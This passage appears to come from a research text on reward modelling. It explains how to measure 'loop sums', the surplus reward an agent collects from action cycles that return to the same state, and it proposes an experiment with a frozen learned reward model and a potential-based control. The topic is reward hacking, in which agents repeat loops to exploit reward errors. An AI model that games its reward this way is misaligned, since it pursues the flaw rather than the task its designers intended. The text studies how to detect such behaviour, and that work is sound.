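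Loop sums are easy to calculate when the reward is a piece of code. In the grid world with the key, the faulty function gives 0.04 for a six-action trip to the next square and back. A designer could have found the fault by running the function on those six actions, without training an agent.

Testing a learned reward model requires a larger experiment, in an environment where researchers can save a state exactly and return to it, such as a simulated kitchen or a computer's file system. They would train the reward model, freeze it, and run scripted loops such as opening and closing a drawer or making and undoing an edit. For each loop, they would add up the learned reward and subtract the base reward. If rewards are discounted, they would compare loops that start in the same state. Repeating each loop several times with different camera noise or wording would show how much of the sum is random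 error.

The researchers would then train agents on the frozen reward and see whether they repeat the loops with the largest surplus. As a control, they would remove the loop part of the error and train a second group on the base reward plus the potential-based term that best fits the error. If loop sums cause the repetition, the second group should not repeat the loops. If both groups repeat them equally often, something else must be the cause, such as the learning algorithm or a base reward that already favours the loop.
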